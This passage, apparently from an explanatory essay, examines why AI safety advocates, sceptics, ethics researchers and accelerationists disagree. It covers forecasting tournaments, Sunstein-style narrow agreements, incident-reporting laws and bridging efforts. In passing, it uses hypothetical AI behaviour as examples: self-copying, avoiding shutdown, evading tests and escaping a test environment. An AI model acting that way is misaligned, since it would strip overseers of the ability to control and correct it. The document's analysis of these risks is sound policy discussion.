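The two groups barely converged, and many participants said the project's arguments didn't cause the little movement there was. Both groups agreed that very capable AI was coming, and they nearly agreed about severe harm over the next thousand years, counting a large fall in population or well-being as well as extinction. They disagreed mostly about speed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

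The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

An invented example shows why even a good question changes estimates so little. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 60% chance that testers will find these abilities, and would raise her estimate to 24% if they did and lower it to 14% if they didn't. Her average expected estimate after the test is 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 14% = 20%, the same as before. The two must match, because if she expected the evidence to lower her estimate, she should have lowered it already.

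Her opponent stays near zero whatever the testers find, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that they will find the abilities, and so expects her to end up at 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 14 = 16%. An observer who put that chance at 40% would expect her to end up at 18%, which closes a tenth of the gap. In this example, the question brings the two closer only because they expect different answers to it. If the testers find the abilities, the two end up further apart.

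Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. One reader did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's own first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. More troublingly, both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed peers can be sensible, but it can also be loyalty to a group.

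The project is weak evidence about the most hostile parts of the dispute. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants. The sceptics were mostly forecasters, not accelerationists or ethics researchers, and the published summary includes no measure of how the groups felt about each other. But people can study a question together for weeks, understand each other and still disagree by a factor of more than 100. Ending the hostility between AI factions would therefore probably leave much of their disagreement in place, and they may never cooperate if they wait until they agree.

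In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. They used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts. For instance, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both find extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions.

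This suggests the dispute is less about morals than the accusations imply, though the method may understate the role of values. Guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. The podcast also favours scientific and technical talk, so guests are unlikely to use it to call someone a eugenicist.

### What later forecasts have settled

In 2022 the institute ran a larger tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others (Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3%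 chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.

Those results favour people who expected fast progress, but they don't show who is right about catastrophe. Across all the questions with answers, participants' accuracy was not clearly related to their views on long-term risk.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, with medians of 62% and 70%, while the public's median was 35%. This was a different panel and a different question, so the result doesn't show that the original groups have converged. But it suggests that people who disagree about extinction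 could work together on smaller dangers, such as the cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure that experts and superforecasters most often expected.

The institute could also ask the same 22 people its original question again. Many of the sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger, and the breach at Hugging Face has since provided one.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

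Legal systems have long had to work without agreement on first principles. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people in a legal dispute can agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about the deeper theory. When they disagree about an abstract principle, they turn to something more specific. For example, two judges might both rule that a city must repay a fine, one because she cares about liberty and the other because he cares about equal treatment.

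Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using such agreements to bring together people who worry about AI's near-term effects and people who worry about its long-term effects. They think the method suits urgent issues on which nobody can resolve the underlying disagreements soon. Such an agreement helped countries with very different philosophies adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

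Stix and Maas fear that officials will treat a divided field as a set of interest groups, and cite three historical cases in support. A bitter public debate about nanotechnology in 2003 caricatured the field and may have reduced its political influence. Biologists, by contrast, met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. A community of scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them.

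Three chosen cases can't show that unity causes success. The two successes were also easier than the AI dispute in important ways. The biologists at Asilomar were setting rules for their own research, and the scientists who opposed missile defences already agreed on what they wanted. Stix and Maas also had in mind people who all want responsible AI policy, and accelerationists might not describe their goal that way.

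Opposed camps could support a national law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents without accepting each other's reasons. California and New York already have such requirements. A safety advocate could support the law because reports of near misses would give early warning that people were losing control of AI. An ethics researcher could support it because a record of wrongful arrests and refused benefits would help victims hold someone liable. An accelerationist could support it because a single federal reporting duty is less burdensome than a licence and could replace fifty state rules, and because the reports might show that disasters are rare.

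The agreement gets harder once somebody drafts the bill. The table gives plausible positions, not the results of a survey.

| Detail | Safety advocate | Ethics researcher | Accelerationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as serious? | A model that evades its tests, even if nobody is hurt | A wrongful arrest based on an ordinary system's output | Deaths or very large financial losses |
| Who must report? | Developers of the most powerful models | Anyone who uses AI to make decisions about people | Large companies, with startups exempt |
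| Who reads the reports? | Officials, with dangerous details kept secret | The public and the people harmed | Officials, with no use in lawsuits |

Critics can fairly object that such agreements postpone a fight without preventing it. The three people accepted the law because each imagined a different version of it. Leaving the details to a regulator only moves the fight into rulemaking, where companies can usually afford more lawyers than anyone else. People also interpret a rule according to their reasons for supporting it, so unforeseen cases will divide them again. If a model copies itself onto another computer and does no damage, the safety advocate will think the law was written for this event, while the accelerationist will consider it a bug.

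By Sunstein's standard, though, "report serious incidents" is still an abstraction rather than an agreement on particulars, because it hides a disagreement about what "serious" means. The agreement would be sturdier if the factions listed the incidents in the bill itself, for example a death, a wrongful arrest and an AI system's escape from a test environment. Each faction would then get something it wanted and could see what it had conceded. The list would probably be short, and some of the coalition might leave while it was being written, but they would do so before the law passed rather than after.

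The loggers and environmentalists show that opponents can settle details. In 2008, seven years after their ceasefire, they were still agreeing on temporary limits to logging over one million hectares (Rainforest Solutions Project, *Forest companies and environmentalists reach agreement*, 2008). AI changes too quickly for a 15-year negotiation, so a reporting law would need a deadline for revising the list.

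### Do current bridging efforts work?

Several people and organizations are trying to bring the AI factions together, but there is very little evidence about whether they succeed. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to found, has both safety and ethics in its name and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Attendance figures can't show whether participants go on to write papers together or support the same bill. Existing co-authorship data run only to 2025, too early to show much effect. Researchers could update those data in a few years and compare attendees with similar people who did not attend.

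The fullest practical advice comes from Bristow and colleagues, who suggest five ways for opposed camps to work together. They give examples of people trying each one but don't measure the results. They also think the general lessons apply to tensions with accelerationists, though their examples mostly concern the safety and ethics camps.

One suggestion is to build institutions in which different teams handle different concerns. A government office could have one team for discrimination by AI systems and another for dangerous AI capabilities. Its staff would not have to agree on which matters more, though whoever sets the budget would still have to decide.

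Another approach is to form broad collaborations on specific demands. One example is an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluators of AI systems, which would protect them from punishment for good-faith testing. This kind of demand is promising because researchers who test for bias and researchers who test for dangerous abilities both need the protection, and neither group has to give anything up to get it.

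They also advise testing contested claims, as the experiments on the distraction charge did. But Arvind Narayanan changed his mind for other reasons, and good evidence may persuade newcomers more than it persuades people who have already taken a side in public.

Bristow and colleagues' fourth suggestion is for people to say openly when they agree with the other side, as when an ethics researcher admits that not all of the excitement about AI is hype, or a safety researcher criticizes colleagues who dismiss discrimination. The chatbot experiments give this some support, though the effect was short-lived. The last suggestion is to let the public help decide, for example through citizens' meetings on AI such as the Collective Intelligence Project's Alignment Assemblies. These could make a decision more legitimate, at least to people who hold no moral conviction about it.

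Some people reject bridging. Bristow and colleagues believe these people are a minority but cite no survey that counts them. Others would take part under certain conditions. For instance, some ethics researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Such an acknowledgment resembles the symbolic concessions that softened some absolutists in the Israeli–Palestinian experiments. Safety advocates who agree that this talk benefits companies could say so without lowering their estimate of the danger.
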